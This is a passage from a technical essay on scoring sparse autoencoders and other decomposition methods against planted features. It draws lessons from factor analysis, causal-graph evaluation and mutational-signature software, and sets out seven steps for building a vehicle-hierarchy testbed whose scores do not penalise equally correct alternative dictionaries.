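x holds the measurements and f the factors. The entries of Λ, called *loadings*, are the weights of the factors in each measurement, and u is the part of each measurement that it shares with no other. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of x is ΛΛᵀ plus a diagonal matrix for u. Any rotation R leaves this unchanged, because (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Infinitely many loading matrices therefore fit equally well, as Preacher and MacCallum (2003) point out in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*. Standard factor analysis uses only variances and covariances, so unlike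 ICA it gets no help from non-Gaussian factors.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone chose between rotations by *simple structure*, which means that each factor should have high loadings on its own group of measurements and low loadings on the rest. To show that this preference leads to real causes, he devised the *box problem*. He computed 20 measurements from the length, width and height of each of 20 boxes, such as the logarithm of one dimension or the sum of two squares. He then analysed the correlations as if he didn't know where the measurements came from. The three factors he first extracted matched none of the dimensions, but rotating them to simple structure recovered length, width and height.

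His choice of measurements helped him recover the planted dimensions. A designer could instead record only length + width, width + height and length + height, measuring each several times with separate errors. Three factors representing these sums would give every measurement a single loading, while the planted dimensions would give it two. Simple structure would therefore favour the sums, much as sparsity favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

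The box problem was also only one test. *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices* describes it and two later problems, on balls and cups of coffee, as each a single demonstration. A later version of the box problem, with 26 measurements, became a standard example for comparing rotation methods. Browne (2001) uses it in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, which focuses on complicated loading patterns where the usual methods do poorly. Jennrich and Trendafilov (2005), in *Independent component analysis as a rotation method*, rotated by ICA instead and called the result "a very different solution".

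### Tom Swift's metal boxes

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, planted a similar list to argue the opposite case. His fictional researcher, Tom Swift, has to classify 63 unfamiliar metal boxes. Five quantities describe each box completely: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift's staff measure these and six others that depend on them, such as volume, weight and surface area. Swift then follows a common procedure, in which he computes principal components, keeps those that explain more variance than a single measurement does, and rotates them so that they stay uncorrelated.

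Three components explained 90.7 percent of the variance, and Swift named them compactness, intensity and shortness. Intensity combined density with cost, and compactness combined thickness and width with volume, weight and other measurements. This account is plausible but wrong, and it does not qualify as an equally correct alternative because the planted quantities determine every measurement exactly, while the three components leave almost a tenth of the variance unexplained.

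With four components, the analysis separated thickness, width and length, but Swift had no theory that would have made him prefer four. He then added nine measurements, including hardness and melting point, and kept five components. They explained almost 90 percent of the variance, and he called them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Thickness and width were again in the same component. Armstrong concluded that researchers should state in advance how many factors they expect, of what kinds, and how the factors relate, because otherwise they have no standard for judging the result.

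Preacher and MacCallum replied that Swift's method was at fault, not factor analysis. They list six mistakes, including the rule for choosing the number of components and the requirement that components be uncorrelated. The planted dimensions were correlated because Armstrong had made each box at least as wide as it was thick and at least as long as it was wide. In 10,000 boxes that Preacher and MacCallum generated this way, thickness and width had a correlation of 0.60. Because Swift's method required uncorrelated components, it couldn't return the planted list. Most ICA algorithms can't return "dog" and "golden retriever" for the same reason.

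The original data were no longer available, so they analysed a correlation matrix that the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker had reconstructed. Two standard checks, one of which compares the data with random numbers, indicated four factors. When they allowed the factors to correlate, the four were thickness, width, length, and a blend of density and cost.

This is a good defence for the three dimensions, although Preacher and MacCallum chose four factors partly for ease of interpretation and already knew the answer. For density and cost, their reply implies that the planted list was the wrong standard. In this model, a common factor must influence at least two measurements, and only one of the eleven depended on cost per pound, so an analyst who returned four factors would have made no mistake under the model's assumptions.

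Researchers changed their practice slowly. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968), in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, surveyed 46 papers and found that two-thirds gave no measure of reliability. Preacher and MacCallum still found Swift's recipe in psychology journals more than 30 years later. They recommend using several checks on the number of factors, allowing correlated factors, and publishing all the loadings, not only the large ones. *Factor Analysis* (2004), an encyclopedia entry, suggests another reason to distrust Swift's components. A real common factor can reappear when researchers measure other things, but principal components depend on the measurements chosen. Swift's separate component for width did not reappear when he added measurements.

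### Causal discovery

In causal discovery, researchers try to infer from data which variables influence which others. They draw the answer as a graph of arrows without loops. Here are three graphs for the variables A, B and C:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

The causal graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are generally dependent but become independent once we know B. A method that relies only on such independences can't distinguish these graphs, which together form a *Markov equivalence class*. Two widely used algorithms, PC and GES, therefore return a class instead of a single graph. The graph A → B ← C is the only member of its class, because it makes A and C independent until we know B.

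The usual score for an estimated causal graph, the *structural Hamming distance*, counts wrong edges. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, instead count wrong predictions about the effects of interventions. We can predict what would happen to C if we forced B to take a certain value by using passive observations and adjusting for the direct causes of B, which the graph shows. The *structural intervention distance* (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph can give the wrong effect of the first on the second.

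In one of their examples, with five variables and so 20 ordered pairs, two estimated graphs each have one wrong edge. One has an unnecessary arrow, but all 20 of its predictions are still correct. The other has a reversed arrow, and 8 of its predictions are wrong.

When an algorithm returns a class of graphs, Peters and Bühlmann report the SIDs of its best and worst members as bounds. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, which has six ordered pairs of variables. The SID is 0 for the true graph, 3 for A ← B → C and 6 for the reversed chain. An algorithm that found exactly the right class would therefore have bounds of 0 and 6, the best and worst possible scores.

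They also tested several algorithms on random graphs. These are the average results for five variables:

| Method | SID with 100 samples | SID with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Search that assumes equal noise in all variables | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| GES | 3.3 to 6.9 | 1.9 to 6.3 |
| PC | 4.3 to 7.7 | 3.0 to 6.7 |
| Random graph, ignoring the data | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The lower bound counts errors that even the best graph in the class makes, and more data reduced it. The gap between the bounds comes from disagreement within the class, and more data didn't shrink it for either algorithm. The upper bound is pessimistic, since nobody has to choose the worst graph, but it is a useful warning. With 100 samples, a random graph did better than PC's upper bound in 77 of 100 trials.

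The first row shows how much the class depends on the assumptions. The noise was equal in all variables, which is enough to determine the whole graph. PC and GES don't assume equal noise, so they can't narrow the answer down in the same way.

When the true graph is known only up to a class, Peters and Bühlmann score only the pairs on which all members of the class agree. This treats every member equally, but it may leave no pairs to score. The three graphs above disagree about all six pairs, so any estimate, even a graph with no arrows, would have an SID of zero. A perfect score therefore means little unless we also know how many pairs were scored.

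The SID also doesn't penalize extra arrows if a graph contains all the true ones. Even a graph with an arrow between every two variables can then score zero, the best possible score, much as R² doesn't penalize spare latents. Peters and Bühlmann suggest also reporting the difference in the graphs' number of arrows.

### How many components?

Researchers who apply ICA to brain scans have to choose the number of components, and *Functional Subdivision of Group-ICA Results of fMRI Data Collected during Cinema Viewing* notes that there is no exact rule for choosing it. In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, the brain's visual network split in two when the researchers used five components. With ten, the network for movement and touch split into one part for the face and one for the body. *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* found high-quality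 decompositions at both 20 and 70 components. Nobody planted these networks, so we can't say that either number is wrong.

Cancer researchers have studied the same problem with planted answers. Causes of mutation such as tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light each leave a characteristic mixture of mutations in DNA, called a *mutational signature*. The most common classification has 96 types of mutation, so a signature is a list of 96 proportions. A tumour's mutation counts are a weighted sum of signatures. This is X = DC again, except that D, like C, must be non-negative.

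Wu, Chua and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of mutational signature software on correlated signatures*, planted two common signatures, SBS1 and SBS5, in 20 data sets of 500 artificial tumours each. SBS1 consists almost entirely of four mutation types, while SBS5 is spread over many. The data sets differed in the ratio of the two signatures and in how strongly their amounts were correlated. Fifteen programs had to choose the number of signatures themselves, and they made several kinds of error:

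- Two programs, sigminer and SignatureAnalyzer, often *split* SBS5 by moving some of its peaks into a separate signature.
- Several others *merged* SBS1 and SBS5 when SBS1 mutations were at least twice as common.
- Two returned nearly identical *copies*. In one run, a program found four versions of each signature.

Wu and colleagues counted a planted signature as found if its cosine with some returned signature exceeded 0.9. They divided the number found by the number returned to get precision, and by two, the number planted, to get recall. A program that returned SBS1 correctly and SBS5 in two pieces, neither of them close enough to count, would have a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2. But adding the two pieces in a fixed proportion gives SBS5 exactly, so the split needn't lose any information. The test's designer can reject the split only by asking for the smallest number of signatures.

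Wu and colleagues then set the programs to return two signatures. Sigminer and SignatureAnalyzer stopped splitting SBS5 and became much more accurate, so their main problem had been choosing the number of signatures. The programs that had merged the signatures still merged them.

A short calculation shows why a merge can be hard to rule out. Write S₁ and S₅ for the two signatures, and suppose that a tumour has a mutations from the first and b from the second. Then

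$$a\,S_1 + b\,S_5 = \left(a - \tfrac{b}{2}\right) S_1 + b\left(S_5 + \tfrac{1}{2} S_1\right)$$

If a is at least b/2 in every tumour, SBS1 and the merged signature fit all the data exactly with non-negative weights. Only a tumour with relatively few SBS1 mutations could rule out this alternative. But the four best programs usually recovered both planted signatures, except at the most extreme ratios and the highest correlation. The merge was therefore probably a real error in most of the data sets.

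Newer programs use more careful methods to choose the number of signatures. *SUITOR* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2022) hides some of the mutation counts and chooses the number that best predicts them. In 20 runs with one planted signature, it found exactly one every time, while SignatureAnalyzer added a false signature in 17 of them.

Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, compared 14 programs. They tested most of them both with the number of signatures the program chose and with the true number, to separate errors caused by a wrong count from other errors in the signatures. MutSpec did about equally well either way, so a wrong count did not explain its errors. In scenarios with at least 25 signatures, their own program, SigProfilerExtractor, had an F1 of about 0.90 and all the others were below 0.80,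 although Wu and colleagues point out that it had been optimised on those data.

SigProfilerExtractor also checks whether a combination of known signatures can explain each extracted signature before reporting it as new. In one example, an extracted signature was a combination of SBS1, SBS2 and SBS13. The check treats such a merge as a coarser description rather than a discovery. However, it relies on a catalogue that researchers derived partly with an earlier version of the same program.

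### How far the comparison goes

The bounds from causal discovery carry over well to simple testbeds. In the Gaussian plane, for example, every correct answer has a decoder MCC between 0.71 and 1, so a score in that range is not evidence of an error. Researchers can also adapt the experiments with a fixed number of signatures by training an SAE with exactly as many latents as there are planted features and seeing which errors remain.

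But a Markov equivalence class is a finite list of graphs that an algorithm can work out from any one of them. Equivalent dictionaries often form a continuous range, and none of the theorems discussed so far fully describes the equivalent dictionaries for a large planted tree with correlated features. All the graphs in a class also have the same variables, so the question of how A affects C applies to each graph. Two equivalent dictionaries may have no features in common, and then a question about particular features doesn't apply to both.

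Factor analysts and cancer researchers usually look for fewer hidden causes than they have measurements, whereas SAE researchers expect more features than dimensions. Thurstone's rule of simple structure also depends on measurements that involve only some of the factors. Random planted directions lack this kind of sparsity, so the rule gives no guidance for them.

Cancer researchers have another advantage, because they can often produce a signature in the laboratory. Lee and colleagues also used data from human cells that other researchers had exposed to one known cause of mutations at a time. With a cosine threshold of 0.8, SUITOR recovered 10 of 11 distinct signatures and SignatureAnalyzer recovered 9, while at 0.9 both recovered 7. Researchers can't isolate a language model's features this way. They can give the model a text about dogs, but the same text also has a language, a grammar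 and a tone, and may well mention a breed.

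## How can a testbed be built and scored so that a correct alternative is not marked wrong?

The designer of a testbed controls every input, so they can work out which other lists of features would be correct before training anything, then choose the data and the score accordingly. The seven steps below do this for one small testbed.

The testbed has a parent feature, "vehicle", and four children: "car", "bus", "tram" and "bicycle". Their directions, p for the parent and c₁ to c₄ for the children, are perpendicular unit vectors in a space with more than five dimensions. Every active feature has strength 1, and no vehicle has two types. Sixty percent of inputs contain no vehicle, and their activation is zero. The other 40 percent come in two versions.

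- *Version A.* Every vehicle has a type, and each type appears on 10 percent of inputs.
- *Version B.* Some vehicles have no type. They appear on 8 percent of inputs, and so does each of the four types.

Families like this are common in planted data. The trees in SynthSAEBench contain 2,688 parents with four mutually exclusive children each.

### Step 1: List the changes that leave the data and the assumptions intact

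The designer has to write down the assumptions first, because the equivalence class depends on them. Here, directions have length 1, coefficients are not negative, and no input may have more active features than it has on the planted list. The designer then tries each known kind of change, such as rotating, shifting, merging and splitting. After rescaling each direction to length 1, the designer finds three useful examples besides reordering.

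- *The averaged list* (Version A). We add the average of the four children to the parent and subtract it from each child. The list now describes an average vehicle and how each type differs from it.
- *The mirrored list* (Version A). The activations span only four dimensions. Reflecting the five planted directions across that space leaves every activation in place, but turns the parent into 0.6p + 0.4(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).
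- *The folded list* (both versions). Each child's direction becomes p + cᵢ, and the parent's latent is active only on vehicles without a type. Version A has no such vehicles, so four latents are enough.

Requiring perpendicular directions as well excludes the averaged and folded lists, but not the mirrored one. The mirrored list belongs to a continuous family of perpendicular lists whose decoder MCC against the planted list runs from 0.60 to 1. In Version B, the same requirement leaves only the planted list. A vehicle without a type shows p by itself, and subtracting p from the other activations gives the children.

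### Step 2: Check for the samples that rule alternatives out

The next check is whether the data contain inputs that would rule out these lists. Version A has five features but only four dimensions of data, and its parent never appears alone. In Version B, a fifth of the vehicles have no type, which determines the parent's direction. In both versions, every child appears with its parent and strength never varies, so neither version can rule out the folded list.

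Varying the strengths independently would remove it, as with dogs and golden retrievers. But the designer would still need an assumption about angles to exclude lists whose children lean slightly away from the parent. The designer could also let each type appear alone on some inputs, but then the features would no longer form a strict hierarchy.

In SynthSAEBench, tied strengths and raised child frequencies make parents harder to tell from their children, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made both settings optional. Without the second, a child meant to appear on 1 percent of all inputs appears on only 1 percent of its parent's inputs. A designer has to balance having inputs where parents appear without their children against keeping children common enough to learn, and should report how often each kind of input occurs.

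### Step 3: Build an alternative by hand and score it

The designer writes each correct alternative as a complete dictionary and runs the scoring code on it, as if a method had returned it. Any points the dictionary loses are a penalty for a correct answer.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* scores a perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones. Two of the damaged SAEs have random weights, and one of those two is tuned to have a realistic number of active latents. The third has shuffled decoder directions. These comparisons test whether a metric gives bad decompositions low scores, but not whether it gives a correct alternative a high score, which could be tested by building such an alternative by hand.

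The table also includes a wrong list for Version A. That list uses one latent for both cars and buses, so it can't distinguish them, and it uses the folded directions for trams and bicycles.

| Version and list | Correct without the perpendicular rule? | Decoder MCC | Activation MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, averaged | Yes | 0.87 | 1 |
| A, mirrored | Yes | 0.60 | 1 |
| A, folded | Yes | 0.71 | 1 |
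| A, cars and buses merged | No | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| B, folded | Yes | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Decoder MCC ranks the wrong list above two correct ones. Activation MCC ranks the lists correctly in Version A but lowers the folded list's score by 0.13 in Version B. Mean firing F1 is even less reliable in Version B. Each folded direction is equally close to the parent and to its own child, so the F1 score is 0.87 or 0.33 depending on how the code breaks ties.

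### Step 4: Compare the training objective at three solutions

When a method has a low recovery score, the designer can investigate why it missed the planted list by computing its training objective for that list, the alternatives and the list the method learned. The table gives two components of common objectives: the mean L1, and the squared error when a Matryoshka SAE reconstructs from its first latent alone. All the lists reconstruct perfectly when they use every latent.

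| Version and list | Mean L1 | Error with the first latent only |
|---|---|---|
| A, planted | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A, averaged | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| A, mirrored | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A, folded | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| B, planted | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| B, folded | 0.53 | 0.56 |

There are three possible diagnoses.

The mirrored list satisfies every assumption, even perpendicularity, and scores the same as the planted list on both measures. Nothing in the activations favours either list, so only new data or a new assumption can distinguish them.

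**An objective can score another list better than the planted one.** In Version B with perpendicular directions, the data and assumptions allow only the planted list, but an L1 penalty is still lower for the folded one, and collecting more data wouldn't change that. The Matryoshka objective ranks these two lists the other way round, but tilting the parent about 19 degrees towards the average child lowers the objective's total error from 0.32 to 0.26. The tilted list has a decoder MCC of 0.93.

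With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the objective in Version B is about 0.07 for the planted list and 0.05 for the folded one. A training run that ends at 0.09 has got stuck, so its recovery score is not evidence about what the objective favours. Tang and colleagues show that points where training can get stuck are widespread, and that latents at these points respond to several features at once.

A further check is to start training at the planted dictionary. If training moves away from it and the loss falls, the objective is responsible for the departure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one of their toy SAEs this way to rule out a local minimum as the explanation. The losses should be compared under the training run's own settings, because the planted dictionary can have a higher error than the learned one when the limit on active latents is too low.

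For a fair comparison, the planted directions also need the kind of encoder a trained SAE would use. The perfect SAE in the benchmark audit returns the exact planted coefficients, which an ordinary encoder may be unable to compute when directions overlap. One remedy is to fix the decoder at the planted directions and train only the encoder. If the loss stays well above its value with exact coefficients, the encoder is probably the bottleneck.

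### Step 5: Score at the level the data support

In Version A, the data determine the total vector for each type, p + cᵢ, but not how to divide it between parent and child, so we can divide it by a fixed rule. The average of a list's totals for the four types represents the parent, and each total minus that average represents a type. If we apply this rule to both the learned and the planted list before comparing directions, every correct list scores 1. The list that merges cars and buses scores 0.83 because its totals for the two are the same.

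In Version B, the data determine the parent's direction and the plane that each child spans with it. The designer can compare these planes by subspace overlap, or remove the parent's direction from every child before comparing. Either way, the folded list scores 1. But if the designer required perpendicular directions, the ordinary decoder MCC is the right score, and 0.77 reflects a real error.

Some classes have no convenient standard form. For these, the designer can search for the member closest to the learned list and score the list against it. The designer can also report the best and worst scores across the class, as Peters and Bühlmann do for causal graphs.

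### Many-to-one scoring

Activity needs its own solution. The folded list in Version B spreads "vehicle" over five latents, so the best single latent has recall 0.2 and F1 0.33. If we count a vehicle as detected when any of the five is active, F1 is 1. Scores that let several latents stand for one feature are called *many-to-one*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made an early attempt at this on a trained network. In an example prompt, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a book to someone, and GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". They labelled each prompt with the two names and their order, but didn't assume that each label had its own latent. When describing a latent, they also considered combinations of labels, such as a certain order together with any of up to ten names.

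The control test let each edit remove or add up to k latents, chosen separately for every prompt. A reference dictionary built from the labels needed to swap only one feature. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names, and to a small extent the name itself, with edits of two to six latents. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more. This test can accept a dictionary that divides the task differently than the researchers did, as long as editing a few latents is enough.

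Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, build groups of latents for concepts that people have marked in photographs. Their method treats each latent as on or off and proceeds in rounds:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the concept, usually giving precision more weight than recall.
2. Remove the inputs on which that latent is active from the target.
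3. Choose the latent that best matches what is left, and stop when the group's F1 no longer improves or the group has three members.

Precision gets more weight because other latents can cover the examples that one latent misses. These groups of up to three latents matched the concepts better than single latents did for all four SAE designs. But our folded list would still score too low under that limit, because its F1 for "vehicle" is 0.75 with three latents and reaches 1 only with five. A group score should therefore be used together with the hand-built test.

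Thresholds can cause a similar problem. To measure splitting, Cao and colleagues check whether adding a latent to a probe raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03, and they count a concept as represented only if the F1 exceeds 0.4. The best single latent for "vehicle" would fall short of 0.4. If a parent had 100 equally common children, each of the first few latents would raise F1 by only about 0.02, so the 0.03 threshold would miss the split.

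A rule based on precision does not need a fixed group size. According to Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used such a rule on a transformer trained on chess games. For each property of the board, they collected every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 on training games, then predicted the property in new games whenever any of those latents was active. The best SAEs scored 0.85, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights. In our example, all five folded latents have perfect precision for "vehicle", so the rule would accept the whole group. It would reject the merged latent as a detector of cars, because half of its activity is on buses.

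Klotz and colleagues add a second test that uses pairs of images differing in one attribute to check whether the matched latents respond to the change. On a testbed, the designer can switch off one planted feature instead. If "car" is switched off and "vehicle" stays on, the folded list's car latent switches off and its "no type" latent switches on. A one-to-one test would wrongly record that a vehicle had just appeared, while the group of five correctly stays active.

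### How much freedom does the scorer allow?

A many-to-one score can be so permissive that any method passes. If it allows any linear formula over all the latents, every complete basis recovers every planted coefficient. The averaging rule for Version A has the same weakness. It uses only totals, so a complete basis of random directions with nearly all of them active would also score 1. Before applying the rule, the scorer must check that the list stays within the stated limit of two active features.

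Descriptions can be too flexible in the same way. Makelov and colleagues point out that if descriptions of a latent's activity are scored only by precision and recall, the best one is a list of the inputs on which the latent is active. A useful description also has to be simple, and simplicity is harder to measure.

We can count part of this freedom in bits. Choosing one latent from 4,096 takes 12 bits, and choosing three takes about 33, because there are about 11 billion possible groups. If each group's activity on each input were an independent coin toss, we would expect about one group to match any given set of 33 yes-or-no labels by chance. The designer should therefore choose groups on one set of inputs and score them on another.

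Testing on new inputs removes lucky matches, but random directions also carry real information about the features. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE's match score rises with dictionary size, so they subtract this score from the trained SAE's. Even with this correction, the adjusted score of TopK SAEs on photographs of birds kept rising up to 2,048 latents, although the SAEs' response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply.

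A random dictionary is a fair baseline only if it has as many latents as the trained one, has about the same L0, and is scored by the same rule. Even a baseline as simple as a latent that is always on can do well. In both versions of our testbed, it has an F1 of 0.57 for "vehicle", which is well above the F1 of the folded list's best single latent and only 0.18 below a group score of 0.75.

Random baselines have changed the interpretation of real results. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These did much worse than normal SAEs trained on the same task, but about as well as SAEs trained on web text. Shi and colleagues review experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen or barely changed directions scored 0.87 on automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When each probe could use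 only one latent, the restricted SAEs scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The gap widened when probes could use five latents. A more flexible scoring rule therefore doesn't always favour the random dictionary, and the designer has to measure the baseline for each rule.

It also helps to score features that the method can't have learned. The benchmark audit did this with the 12,288 rarest features of SynthSAEBench, which its SAEs were too narrow to cover. With 100 latents removed, targeted probe perturbation correlated at 0.75 with decoder MCC on those features, but at only 0.46 with decoder MCC on the features the SAEs could cover. A good measure of recovery should correlate more strongly with MCC on the features the SAEs could cover.

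### Step 6: Vary the structure that the method's design assumes

A method can also do well because its design matches the testbed designer's choices. To guard against this, the designer can identify what the method assumes and also plant something different. Planting the folded list in Version B leaves the activations unchanged but reverses the ranking, as it did for dogs and golden retrievers. The decoder MCC of an ideal SAE with a weak L1 penalty rises from 0.77 to 1, while that of the tilted Matryoshka solution falls from 0.93 to 0.69. Because the ranking depends on the planted list, it can't show which method extracts information from the data better.

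The number of parents should also vary. A Matryoshka SAE whose first group contains one latent matches a testbed with one parent. Planting three parents, or changing the size of the first group, would show how much of the SAE's score depends on that match.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies, strengths and tree depth of SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs generally kept their lead in recovery, but standard L1 SAEs had the best decoder MCC when strengths varied more. This is useful evidence of robustness, but none of these changes makes a child's direction point partly along its parent's, which is the condition that reverses the ranking in our example. Conclusions about benchmarks can be less robust. In the audit, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and decoder MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the same synthetic model.

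### Step 7: State the claim with its class

The final report should name the class along with the score, because the same score can support different claims.

| Testbed | What a perfect class-level score supports |
|---|---|
| Version A | The method found what vehicles have in common on average and how the types differ. The division between parent and children remains open. |
| Version B, overlapping directions allowed | The method found the direction of "vehicle" and the plane that each type spans with it. |
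| Version B, perpendicular directions required | The method found all five directions, up to order. |

The report should also give the scores of the hand-built alternatives, the limits on groups of latents, and the result for a random dictionary. For example, a method might return the folded list in Version B and get a decoder MCC of 0.77. If the designer required perpendicular directions, the report should say that the method found the parent but tilted every child towards it by 45 degrees. If the designer allowed directions to overlap, the report should say that the method found a correct list and that the 0.23 shortfall comes from the metric.
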